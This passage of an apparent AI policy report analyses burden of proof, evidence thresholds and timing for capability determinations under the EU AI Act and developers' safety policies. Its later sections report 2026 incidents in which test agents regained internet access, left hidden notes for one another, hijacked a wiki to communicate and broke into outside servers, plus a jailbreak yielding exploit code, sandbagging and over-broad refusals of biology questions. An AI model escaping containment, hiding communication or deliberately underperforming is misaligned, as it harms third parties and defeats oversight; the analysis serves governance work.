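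The inquiry group could overrule one of the world's largest companies because it had full-time staff and legal powers to demand evidence. The people who made the decision could read that evidence, unlike most members of the Scientific Panel. By law, they had 24 weeks to decide, which the authority could extend by up to eight weeks. That would be too slow for most AI models, since a developer could release a model and replace it in that time.

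A similar group for AI would probably need to be small, perhaps three to five people released from their other jobs for a few weeks. Technical staff would have to run the tests for them on a version of the model without safeguards. The Scientific Panel has 60 members, so it could supply the group and still exclude anyone with a tie to the developer. It would struggle to supply the technical staff, and the AI Office has too few to lend.

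The EU might also have legal trouble handing over the decision. Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, EU law has limited how much discretion the Commission can delegate to an outside body, and judging whether a model has high-impact capabilities involves a lot of discretion. The Commission could keep the formal decision but promise to follow the group's finding unless it published reasons for not doing so. The experts would then decide most cases in practice, and a developer could still challenge the result by taking the Commission to court.

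## Who has to prove what when the evidence is uncertain?

Any of these deciders will sometimes face a case like METR's November review of Anthropic, in which people who had seen the evidence couldn't tell whether the models had crossed a threshold. The decider still has to rule, so the outcome depends on who has to prove what.

What people usually call the burden of proof covers three rules that a law can set separately. Suppose a developer and a regulator disagree about whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. One rule determines which of them has to produce test results. Another, the standard of proof, sets how convincing those results must be, from reasonable suspicion to near certainty. The third determines who loses by default if the results are inconclusive. A law could require the developer to hand over every test result and still have the regulator lose if the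 results are inconclusive. Capability tests often give mixed results, so the default may decide more cases than the tests do.

### The presumption in the AI Act

If a model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the AI Act puts the whole burden of proof on the developer. Under Article 52, the European Commission doesn't have to show that the model is powerful, and it must reject a rebuttal that isn't "sufficiently substantiated". So if the evidence for and against the model is evenly balanced, it stays classified as posing systemic risk.

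Below the threshold, the burden of proof falls on the Commission. Take the model described earlier, trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, and a second model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 whose test results are equally mixed. The Commission must justify designating the first, but the second is in the category unless its developer can rebut the presumption. Such a small difference in compute is almost no evidence about which model is more dangerous. Any presumption produces odd results near its edge, and lawmakers accept them because the presumption settles most cases without an argument.

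The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what counts as a substantiated argument, which the Act doesn't do. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they don't bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The simplest rebuttal is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer should send the benchmark results it has. If it hasn't finished training the model, it can send forecasts based, for example, on how scores rise as training runs get larger. Forecasts partly solve the problem that Article 52 can require a developer to make its case before the model exists. The Commission also strongly advises developers to describe anything else that affects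 capability, such as the number of parameters, the training methods and the tools the model will use.

The model is compared with the best models at the time of notification, so the standard rises as those models improve. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations might have been among the leaders in 2023 but far behind them in late 2026, and its developer would then have a decent argument for exempting it. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The developer of a very large model that can only do one narrow task, such as forecasting the weather, has an easier argument, because the Commission wouldn't treat the model as general-purpose.

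The company with the best model can't use this rebuttal, because its own model sets the standard. The company would have to argue that the model presents no systemic risk despite its capabilities, and the Commission rules out the most obvious reason, that its safeguards are good. That exclusion makes sense, because if safeguards could take a model out of the category, its developer would no longer have a duty to keep checking that they worked.

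A comparison with the leading models could also exempt a model that is less capable than they are but still dangerous. However, even after accepting a developer's arguments, the Commission can later designate the same model under the broader criteria in Annex XIII.

It is less clear how convincing the arguments must be. The Commission asks whether they "manifestly" call the presumption into question. That word isn't in Article 52, but it appears in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. The EU's General Court ruled against TikTok's owner, ByteDance, over a similar presumption under that law in 2024. The Commission's wording may not make the test stricter, because Article 52 requires the developer to demonstrate that there is no systemic risk, which sounds harder than calling a presumption into question. But "manifestly" suggests that the doubt has to be obvious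 and not just arguable. A developer with mixed test results would probably fail under either wording.

The developer's duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, and the European Commission doesn't suspend them while it considers the developer's arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the Commission relied on incomplete or misleading information.

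### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025

Two leading developers faced the same choice under their own rules in 2025, and both chose more safeguards while the evidence was uncertain.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a kind of presumption in favor of stricter safeguards. The company could release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. Until it had established that, it had to apply the next level of safeguards, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The relevant threshold was CBRN-3, which concerns help with weapons of mass destruction for people with a basic technical background.

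The company judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below this threshold. But the model had improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons, so Anthropic began preparing the stronger safeguards for its next model. That model, Claude Opus 4, came out in May 2025 and did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the tasks. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 but "could not rule out the need", so it applied the safeguards.

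The presumption did not apply to every model. Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4 alongside the more capable Opus 4. Sonnet 4 had improved less, and Anthropic found that it did not approach the threshold.

To meet ASL-3, Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor conversations and block help with biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. It expected moderate extra computing costs and some wrongly blocked questions. Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

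OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use other software for its user. OpenAI's High level for biology means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company had no "definitive evidence" of this but treated the model as High anyway. An OpenAI employee quoted in Fortune (2025) thought releasing the model without safeguards like the company's would have been "deeply irresponsible". The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, recommended this approach to other developers in *Risky Business*.

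Neither company claimed that its model had crossed the threshold. Both acted on evidence short of proof, but neither said how far short. A company that can't rule out a crossing might think the chance is 2% or 40%. A presumption is also weaker inside a company than in law, because the same organization supplies the evidence, judges it and pays for the safeguards if it fails to rebut the presumption.

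### What they do now

OpenAI has kept its precautionary rating for biology. The *GPT-5* system card applied the same reasoning to GPT-5, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* treated all three versions of GPT-5.6 as High. In September 2026, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported the results of four tests for the High level.

| Skill tested | Mark, based on human experts | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
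|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that usually comes from hands-on work | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra beat the mark on three of the four tests, but on one of those three it did so only because OpenAI counts refusals as successes. That scoring rule acts as a small burden of proof, because it assumes the model could have done what it refused to do. OpenAI suspects that two of the tests have become too easy, and says laboratory studies may change its conclusion.

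OpenAI resolved the doubt the other way for Critical, its highest level. Astra fell short of OpenAI's cutoffs on four tests of designing or predicting biological systems, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical in biology. But OpenAI calls the cutoffs preliminary, and it based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. In separate testing by SecureBio, a nonprofit, one of Astra's answers earned full marks on a test of evading biosecurity screening, though SecureBio's experts were unsure the method would be practical.

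Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. It treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached CB-1, which is similar to the threshold it couldn't rule out Opus 4 having reached. It concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic had revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026, shortly before releasing Mythos 5, so the CB-2 conclusion isn't strictly comparable with earlier ones.

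Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that the verdict depended mostly on the model's failure to show expert judgment and ideas in tests run by people. That is reasonable evidence, but its strength depends on how often a model that had crossed the threshold would fail the same tests.

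The ruling on CB-2 is therefore less cautious than the one on Opus 4. Under its 2025 rule, Anthropic would have struggled to say that Mythos 5 was sufficiently far from the threshold. But its safeguards were very cautious. It launched Fable 5, the version for general use, with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A company can avoid much of the danger of a wrong ruling by adding safeguards regardless, but if a law depends on the ruling, lawmakers can't assume that every company will do this.

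The consequences of a ruling may explain some of the difference between the two levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic replaced that policy with a substantially different one in February 2026. Still, when the evidence is uncertain, a company will find it easier to rule that a model is below a threshold if the alternative is a pause than if it has the safeguards ready, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.

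OpenAI tightened its security when it suspected that Astra might reach Critical, its highest level for hacking, and confirmed after more tests that the model had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened its protections. If it had waited for confirmation, it would have spent those weeks working on a Critical model with weaker security.

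### How likely is likely enough?

A decider can replace "could not rule it out" with a number by comparing the losses from the two possible mistakes. A false alarm imposes extra duties on a model that has not crossed the trigger, and the resulting loss, F, includes the useful work those duties prevent. A miss leaves a model that has crossed the trigger without those duties, and the expected harm from this is M.

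If p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, the average loss is (1 − p) × F from treating it as crossed and p × M from treating it as not crossed. The decider should therefore treat the model as crossed whenever p is greater than F/(F + M). If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm (F = 1, M = 20), the cut-off is 1/21, or about 4.8%. These numbers and the ones below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model.

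Suppose that, before testing, a model of a certain kind has a 10% chance of having crossed the threshold, and that the test wrongly flags 10% of the models that have not crossed it. The table shows what a clean result means for 1,000 such models, depending on how many of the models over the threshold the test catches.

| | Test catches 70% | Test catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Clean results among 100 models that have crossed | 30 | 50 |
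| Clean results among 900 models that have not | 810 | 810 |
| Chance that a model with a clean result has crossed | 30 in 840, or 3.6% | 50 in 860, or 5.8% |
| Ruling with a 4.8% cut-off | Not crossed | Crossed |

The same clean result therefore leads to opposite rulings. With these numbers, a developer can rely on a clean result only if the test detects at least about 60% of the models that have crossed the threshold. A small token budget or a model that deliberately underperforms could push a test below that level without changing the reported score. Evaluators also can't easily measure what share of dangerous models a test detects, because they would need models already known to be dangerous.

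A second test can help. If two tests each catch 50% of models that have crossed the threshold, and neither flags the model in question, the chance that it has crossed falls to 3.3%, which is below the cut-off. But this assumes that the tests fail for unrelated reasons. If both use too few tokens and so miss the same models, the second adds very little.

Under a stricter standard of proof, the regulator might have to show that a model had more likely than not crossed the trigger, as in an ordinary civil lawsuit in the US or England. The regulator would then lose even after an alarm from the better test, because 90 of the 160 alarms would be false, leaving only a 44% probability that the model had crossed. That standard makes sense when wrongly finding that a model crossed the trigger is about as bad as missing one that did, which is a strange assumption for a law about catastrophes.

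The formula can also produce extreme results. If a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off would be about 0.1%, and a test would have to catch more than 99% of dangerous models before a clean result could clear any model. In that case, the regulator might as well apply the duties to every model in the group and save the cost of testing.

Koessler and colleagues give a good reason not to follow such calculations mechanically. They point out that anyone setting an acceptable level of risk must weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, and allow for uncertainty about all of it. US aviation limits failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. AI has no risk estimates as reliable as aviation's, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk limits inform decisions but not determine them.

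The formula is still useful for identifying what people disagree about. A developer and a regulator who both accept a clean test result might disagree about the test's quality, the starting probability or how burdensome the duties are. They could run more tests to settle the question of quality, but how much weight to give the harm of missing a dangerous model is partly a judgment about how much danger the public should accept. The starting probability is hard to agree on because someone has to choose which earlier models to compare with. The EU's compute threshold can serve as a very rough substitute, since it treats every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute as likely enough to be dangerous.

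### Should the developer carry the burden?

The main argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they have the evidence. An outsider who had to prove that a model was dangerous would need much of that evidence, and would lose if the developer withheld it.

The burden of proof also affects which tests developers run. If a regulator has to prove that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer has a reason not to test too thoroughly, because a worrying result could become evidence against it. A developer that loses when the evidence is inconclusive has a reason to run better tests, but this works only if it can't leave out unfavorable results. In its guidelines, the European Commission strongly advises developers to send other relevant information, though it doesn't quite require this. But it can reverse its decision if a developer left out something substantial.

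Developers can reply that they would have to prove a negative. Testers can show that a model has an ability by watching the model use it, but if the model fails, that might only mean that they prompted it badly. In the history of its policy, for example, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". So it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it thought the model had crossed the threshold.

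That objection is strong against a rule that demands certainty, but a developer could meet a rule that requires it to bring the probability below a stated cut-off, or a comparative rule like the EU's if its model were well behind the leaders. For a model close to a threshold, better tests may not settle the question. Anthropic's solution is to perform the duty anyway, which is sensible when the duty is to write a report but less attractive when it is to withhold the model.

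Small firms have a different complaint, since they can't spread the cost of lawyers and evaluators over billions of dollars in sales. Maldonado calls duties on models that pose no catastrophic risk a "compliance tax", and argues that rules meant for exceptional cases become less targeted when they cover too many models. A threshold of 10^25 operations affects few small firms, and developers already have much of the information the Commission asks for in a rebuttal. The problem could grow as computing gets cheaper. The presumption can also apply to a company that uses enough compute to modify someone else's advanced model, and that company may know little about how the original developer trained it. A regulator could help by publishing a standard set of tests and running them for small firms.

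Over-caution also harms users. When Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions in Fable 5, it presumably turned away many more students and medical researchers than weapon makers. OpenAI warned that its extra checks on Astra could interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and tasks with no direct connection to hacking. F should include these harms, and a regulator that left them out would set its cut-off too low. A rating is also less informative when a company gives it to every major release, as OpenAI has tended to do with High in biology since 2025.

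Much of this burden comes from attaching every duty to one ruling. Under the AI Act, a model that enters the systemic-risk category gets all the extra duties at once. A law could instead require more evidence for more burdensome duties. If the burden of more testing is a hundredth of the harm from a miss, the formula gives a cut-off of about 1%. If blocking a whole field of science does a quarter as much harm as a miss, the cut-off is 20%. A model with a 5.8% chance of having crossed the threshold would then need more tests, but its developer could still let it answer biology questions.

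## At what point in a model's life should the decision be made?

The chance that a model has crossed a threshold and the harm a decision can prevent both change over the model's life. Before training, a developer knows how much compute it plans to use but can only forecast what the model will be able to do. A few months after release, outsiders know far more, but some of the harm may already have happened. The decision could come at any of six points.

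| Point | What the decider can know | What a ruling can still prevent | Main rules that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned compute, plus forecasts from earlier models | Almost any harm, including theft of the model | AI Act notification |
| During training | Quick test results from unfinished versions | Harm from later versions | The Code of Practice's lighter evaluations |
| Before internal use | Fuller test results | Damage by the company's own agents | SB 53's rules on internal use |
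| Before public release | Results of slow tests with people and outside evaluators | Misuse by customers | The Code's full risk assessment; SB 53's transparency report; voluntary US access |
| After release | How people really use the model | Further misuse, if the developer still controls access | Incident reports; designation by the Commission |
| After others modify it | Often only what the modifier discloses | Very little, if the weights are public | The EU's one-third rule |

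### From the training plan to internal use

The AI Act's two-week notification duty can apply before training begins, when the developer still has time to improve its security before there is a model to steal. But a ruling at this stage can only be about planned compute, which may change. A developer might plan a run of 8 × 10^24 operations, like the result, and add enough reinforcement learning to pass the 10^25 threshold.

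During training, developers can test unfinished versions. The Frontier Model Forum describes one early measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of, say, a scientific text. Developers can track it before fine-tuning, when ordinary benchmarks may reveal little about the model. They can also start with part of a benchmark and run the rest if the score approaches a level that worries them. Under the Code of Practice, companies must run lighter evaluations like these at points they define themselves, for example by time, compute or stage of development.

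Tests run partway through training are better at detecting a dangerous capability than at ruling one out. If a half-trained model can already carry out a complicated attack, the finished model probably can too, but a model that fails the test may still gain the skill later in training.

A company often uses a new model for its own coding and experiments well before releasing it, and some models are never released. An agent with access to internal systems could damage them or leak the weights, and a rule that takes effect only at public release would not apply. SB 53 covers internal use. A large developer's framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or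 on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

That gives the state some information but no say over whether the company starts using the model. The fictional regulator in *The Frontier Scenario* would test a model before its developer could use it internally, which neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires. The AI Act's preamble is ambiguous about internal use. It exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights, but it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

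### Release and modification

Public release is the obvious time for a full assessment. The model is finished, evaluators can run trials with human participants, and the number of people who could misuse the model is about to rise sharply. Signatories of the Code must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the EU market, and they must report the results to the AI Office. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time of release, and the US government's voluntary 30-day access also comes before a launch. But commercial pressure is probably highest then.

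After release, the decider can learn from real use, including uses no tester thought of. The Commission can designate a model at any time, and providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can still add safeguards or withdraw access.

Other companies may also change the model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the modifier would take on a provider's duties only if it used more than 2 × 10^25. If the original has systemic risk and the modifier can't find out how much compute was used to train it, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

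Few companies will reach either number, because fine-tuning usually takes far less compute, and removing a model's safeguards may take less still. The one-third rule therefore covers companies that substantially rebuild a model but misses small changes that make it dangerous. Lowering the fraction wouldn't help much, because a fraction low enough to cover the dangerous changes that use the least compute would also cover a great many harmless ones.

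### The agents that escaped from their tests

In 2026, AI agents at two companies broke into outside organizations during tests. Some of the models were on the market, but the one that did the most damage was never meant for release.

OpenAI began training several internal research models in May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server on May 12, and two weeks later an agent reached the internet, which it was not supposed to be able to do. An internal team saw some of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests, but the managers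 handling the outage didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

The test was ExploitGym, which researchers had also used to compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on these tasks regained internet access and looked for the answers. Starting on July 11, they broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own side three days later and acknowledged its role on July 21.

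An internal model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this. OpenAI described the model as a research prototype that the company never intended to release, and has since deactivated it (OpenAI, 2026). Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol itself also took part and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, the earliest in April, in which Claude models got into real organizations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open by mistake in its setup. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognizing that the target was real. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, concluded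 that it was still in a simulation, and published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. OpenAI later reported that a misconfiguration at Irregular had also given OpenAI's models internet access.

Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and they do look less alarming than OpenAI's, since Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open. But both companies had the same problem with the timing of a determination, because they were running the tests that help them decide which safeguards a model needs and had turned off the usual safeguards to measure its full ability. A developer therefore has to contain a model as if it had crossed a hacking threshold before knowing whether it has, and can base that precaution only on a forecast or early test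 results.

### Does the AI Act apply during testing?

*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on October 14 that the EU was investigating both companies. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In a second round, the office asked how many incidents there had been, how many affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Yam News, a Taiwanese site, reports that both had replied by November 24 and that the Commission wouldn't disclose the number of incidents.

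Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in TNW's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to an agent that escapes during testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing, and he thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters also concludes that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

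Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that an unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares a model's escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for having such a rule, but it doesn't show that the AI Act contains one. The exemption depends on whether a company has put the model on the market, not on where its effects are felt. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, which closely matches OpenAI's description of its main model. The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic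 risk to assess the risks of developing a model as well as those of releasing and using it. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission has also said the rules address AI acting outside human control. But these duties fall on providers of models in the systemic-risk category, which a prototype may never have entered.

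The Commission seems to have a better case on the models the companies were selling. OpenAI had begun supplying GPT-5.6 to some customers before the July break-in, so it can't easily argue that all its testing of that model came before release. The Commission might still have to show that the model was on the EU market at the time. The same argument could cover Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, depending on when each incident happened. But a case limited to these models would leave out the prototype. TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out the same gap in the duty to report serious incidents. All the known break-ins also happened before the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

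OpenAI has filed an EU incident report about a separate episode in the spring, when its agents took over a disused German wiki to exchange messages, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The filing doesn't mean the company accepts the Commission's view of the law. The Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

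American law isn't much clearer. LawAI, a legal research institute, considered whether the Hugging Face breach had to be reported under laws in California, New York and Illinois, and found the answer "far from clear". California's SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

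If Scannell is right, the EU can learn about a model before training but then has little power over it until release. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring containment and incident reporting from the start of training, while leaving duties that concern customers until release. Developers would then have to report on some research that never leads to a product, and might reasonably worry about leaks.

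### Why a ruling goes out of date

Better software, a larger token budget or new tools can make a correct ruling wrong a few months later. For example, a model that can only describe an attack becomes more dangerous when someone connects it to a computer that can carry out the attack.

An assessor could also have underestimated OpenAI's agents by testing them one at a time, even with a large token budget. The agents combined work from separate test runs by sharing notes, and OpenAI concluded that this took their abilities well beyond what one agent might achieve alone.

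A developer that runs a model on its own servers can respond to a new ruling by adding safeguards. Once it has published the weights, anyone can keep a copy, remove the safeguards and add better tools years later. A new ruling could still warn people who defend computer networks, but it couldn't recall the model. So before the weights are published, the decider should ask what people might get the model to do over the next few years, and allow a larger safety margin than for a model that stays on the developer's servers. Nobody knows how large that margin should be, and any choice will hold back some models that would have done no harm. A developer could reduce the guesswork by offering the model through its own servers first and publishing the weights later.

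### Fixed dates or triggering events?

The Code of Practice requires both scheduled reviews and reviews prompted by events. A signatory must update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. It must also update the report when it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because the model has new tools or more computing power, or because a serious incident has occurred.

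Fixed review dates are easy to enforce because outsiders can see whether a company has missed one. They also make it harder for a company to avoid checking its models. But evaluators have to spend time on models that have barely changed, and a lot can happen between reviews. OpenAI's agents left their first note 60 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. If OpenAI had completed a six-month review that day, the next would have been due in November, and even a quarterly review could have come too late.

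Reviews triggered by events can happen sooner, but only if somebody notices the event and understands what it means. OpenAI's staff saw agents misbehaving in May, received an alert in June and dealt with a crashed server in July, and the hacking tests still went ahead. Anthropic didn't discover its April incident until it went looking in July. The developer also usually decides whether an event is serious enough to trigger a review, even though a review could delay its own product. Another problem is that regulators might need to review several companies' models at once after a major incident.

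Anthropic's 2024 policy combined the two approaches. It required a new full assessment when a model's effective compute (which also counts more efficient training) had grown fourfold, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated. A regulator could similarly set a deadline for each review and list a few events that require an earlier one, such as a confirmed break-in, a new kind of tool or a large increase in the token budget. Recognizing these events should take little judgment.

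The cost would depend mostly on what each review involved. Repeating every biology trial twice a year would be expensive and tie up scarce experts. For an unchanged model, evaluators could instead rerun the automated tests with the best current software and a larger token budget, and order a full assessment only if the scores had risen noticeably. That would miss dangers that automated tests can't measure, so the regulator would still need to order a full assessment occasionally, even when the scores hadn't risen.

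## Can a decision be made provisionally in an emergency?

A full assessment of a model can take months, and a dangerous model may do much of its damage in that time. An authority could instead quickly make a provisional ruling, on less evidence than usual, that a model has probably crossed a capability trigger. It would then temporarily restrict the model while it carries out the full review. Developers sometimes do something similar voluntarily, as when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations.

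A law that allows provisional rulings has to specify what counts as an emergency, how much evidence the authority needs, who signs the order, what it can require, when it expires, and how officials confirm or lift it. Suppose a security firm reports on a Friday that a public model will write working attacks on hospital software if a user words the request in a certain way. Officials reproduce the result over the weekend but don't know whether other models can do the same. A sensible order might require the developer to block such requests for 14 days while evaluators find out, rather than take the whole model off the market until further notice.

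### The order against Fable 5

The closest thing to an emergency determination so far is the US Commerce Department's export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Three days after releasing the models, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

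Officials used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export license, effective immediately. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

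The jailbreak that Amazon had reported made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, speaking for the government's side, said this amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

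Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company ran the tests itself and wanted to redeploy its product, but the tests are easy to repeat. Officials could probably have learned the same thing in a day or two by trying the prompts on other companies' models.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The order therefore made the product somewhat safer, but it caused a lot of disruption over what seems to have been a small risk.

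Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues in the government's defense that a fast, broad suspension is the cautious choice when officials fear that foreigners could get dangerous hacking help, and that they can settle the technical merits later. This argument is good for the first weekend, but it gets weaker with each day that officials could have spent running a simple comparison. Public accounts of the letter mention no expiry date that would have pressed them to run it.

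### When does urgency justify weaker evidence?

A shorter order does not by itself justify acting on less evidence, because it reduces both the loss from a false alarm and the harm the order can prevent. In the earlier example, a false alarm caused a loss of 1 unit and a miss caused a loss of 20, which put the cut-off for acting at about 4.8%. If those losses were spread evenly over a year, a one-month order would cause a twelfth of the loss and prevent a twelfth of the harm, so the cut-off would stay the same.

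The cut-off falls if the harm comes early. Suppose attackers would do half of the year's damage in the first month, before their targets had fixed the flaws the model found. A one-month order would still mean losing 1/12 of a unit, but it would prevent 10 units of harm, so the cut-off would drop to about 0.8%. If the developer was about to publish the model's weights, a month's delay could prevent all 20 units, provided the full review reached the right answer, and the cut-off would drop to about 0.4%. These numbers are illustrative, like the earlier ones.

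The calculation also often understates the harm of an interruption by assuming it is the same per day as the harm of a permanent restriction. Businesses that depend on a model can't replace it immediately, whereas a delay before launch disrupts almost nobody. Officials should therefore need much less evidence to postpone a release, especially a release of weights, than to switch off a product that many people already use.

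### What the AI Act allows

The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out the EU's strongest measures against a general-purpose model. Under the AI Act, the Commission may request that a developer comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply.

Before making a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding, as Cornelißen notes. The dialogue is optional, so it need not cause delay in an emergency.

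The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only if it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 attaches no such condition to a withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article requires an evaluation before the milder measure but not before a recall. A court would probably still expect evidence for a recall, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

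In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". His words closely follow Article 93 and add no new policy, but the Commission had not previously mentioned recall in connection with particular incidents. By early December, according to TNW, it had only requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic.

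Article 93 has no expedited procedure and does not make measures temporary. The Act also has no provisional designation. The Commission could use an ordinary designation in an emergency, but six months is a long time to wait for a reassessment if officials acted on evidence gathered in a few days.

### Interim measures for platforms and for models

Two older EU laws deal with urgency more directly. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers how the largest platforms handle content and risk, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers how the most powerful ones treat competitors and customers. Under both, the Commission can order interim measures, which are steps a company must take before the Commission has finished its case. According to Recital 142 of the DSA, the aim is to prevent developments that a final decision could hardly reverse.

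The AI Act itself contains no power to make provisional decisions about general-purpose models in an emergency, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules under the Act, has provided one since August 10. The table compares it with the texts in Prighter's *Article 70 Interim measures* and *Article 24 Interim measures*.

| | DSA, Article 70 | DMA, Article 24 | AI regulation, Article 5(3) |
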